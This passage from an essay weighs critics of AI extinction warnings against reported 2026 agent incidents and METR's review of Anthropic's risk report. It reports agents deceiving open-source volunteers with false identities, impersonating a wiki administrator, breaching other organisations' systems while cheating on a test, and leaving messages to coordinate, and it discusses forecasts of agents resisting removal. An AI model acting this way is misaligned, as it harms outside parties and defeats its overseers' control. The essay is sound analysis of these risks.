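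- During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to try to deceive volunteers who maintain public software.
- OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to collaborate on their tasks, and impersonated its administrator.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

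Paris Marx argues that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. They do get coverage, and a system that can break into another company sounds powerful. OpenAI also got some good publicity from giving a presentation about the Hugging Face attack at Black Hat, a well-known security conference. But if the stories were mainly publicity, the companies should have been eager to tell them. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before the public did, and the Australian government didn't learn of a June breach until September.

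Anthropic played down its own incidents, as companies usually do when a product harms someone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter to Congress in which the company described cases where Claude had hacked outsiders as a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retracted the letter, and Amodei admitted that it "could have been handled better".

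The evidence for these stories doesn't come only from the companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and took no payment from OpenAI. The UK institute, which has no AI to sell, reported an embarrassing incident in its own tests. Both would probably lose funding if people stopped worrying about AI, so they have some interest in the matter, but the organisations whose systems the agents entered had no reason to make up the damage. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told senators in September that they needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI", which lends some support to Marx's complaint about how people tell these stories.

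Moody dislikes the word "rogue" too, because it makes software sound like a person with a grudge. But Moody accepts that the events were serious and admits that they are hard to describe without words like "deception". "Rogue" can be misleading even though the agents did what the reports describe.

### Whether it matters that language models have no goals

Richard Seymour objects that the warnings treat a language model's apparent goals as real causes. In Jacobin, he describes a language model as a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it. In his view, it has no inner life and does not persist between uses, and any goals it has are human purposes "reflected passively in its functional design".

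The Hugging Face attack partly fits this description. The agents were trying to do well on a test, a goal OpenAI had given them. Nothing in METR's findings, as Moody reports them, suggests that they wanted to hurt anybody or had any goal beyond the test. Some agents risked failing their own task and ended their runs early to help the others learn something, which an agent with a built-in urge to survive would not do.

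But the incident also shows that it matters little whether the goals are real. OpenAI chose the purpose but not the means, and the means did the damage. A single run of a model may not persist, but the project did, because the agents left messages that let others continue the work. The argument in the warnings doesn't depend on an urge to survive, either. By that argument, an AI will protect itself when this helps with whatever it is doing, and will sacrifice one copy of itself when that helps.

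Seymour is right that a pattern seen in tests may not hold in new situations, which is a good reason not to assume that a future model will seek power because present ones cheat on tests. It is an equally good reason for companies not to assume, as they do when they release a model, that it will behave well in new situations because it behaved well in tests.

### From capability to extinction

None of the evidence so far shows that AI could kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation, came closest to linking the evidence to that outcome. Moody quotes Cotra saying that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra was judging how the agents were inclined to behave, including how many cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. Cotra also expects that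 by about March 2027 the most advanced agents will be able to run secretly inside an AI company and resist removal.

People inside the companies, at least, can check the forecast about March, but nobody can check the "50 per cent" because nobody knows how much further there is to go. A takeover of one company's computers would also fall far short of killing eight billion people.

Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he found Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how they would kill everyone unconvincing. Soares and Yudkowsky usually answer that you don't need to know how a chess program will beat you to be sure that it will. The comparison only partly holds, because in chess there is generally a way to beat a weaker player, whereas killing everyone might be impossible, or might need factories and laboratories that people could shut down.

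The people who warn of extinction mostly don't say that present systems could cause it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted in November 2025, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he was worried about later ones. So he did not exaggerate what AI could do at the time. Whether he exaggerates the danger depends on systems that don't exist and on the step from those systems to extinction, which no benchmark measures.

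### METR's review of October 2026

The best outside judgement on present danger is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which assesses the risks from the company's own models. The report argues that the models are unlikely to be able to do much harm unnoticed and very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their goals. It also admits that this might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

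In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through bad goals was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

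METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to judge it, pointing out that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. If Gyges is right, METR may have been too lenient, and the risk may be higher than it said. Critics of extinction warnings may suspect the opposite bias, because METR exists to study the loss of control over AI. In that case, its finding of low risk is especially believable because it goes against that bias.

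The review confirms the critics' point that anyone who thinks the AI of mid-2026 was about to kill everybody overestimates it. But it doesn't show that the danger will stay low. If people are safe because AI's abilities are limited, the critics need evidence that AI will stop improving or that the safeguards will work on more capable models. The scores from October 2025 to November 2026 don't suggest that the improvement is about to stop.

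The review supports the warners' claim that nobody has shown how to make a much more capable AI safe, but it doesn't support any particular date or probability of extinction. A model could become capable enough to worry METR and still be unable to kill everyone, or companies could improve their safeguards first. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of these risks is so new that researchers can hardly put a limit on them even a few months ahead. METR's finding appeared in October but applied to July's models, and Anthropic announced a better model within three weeks.
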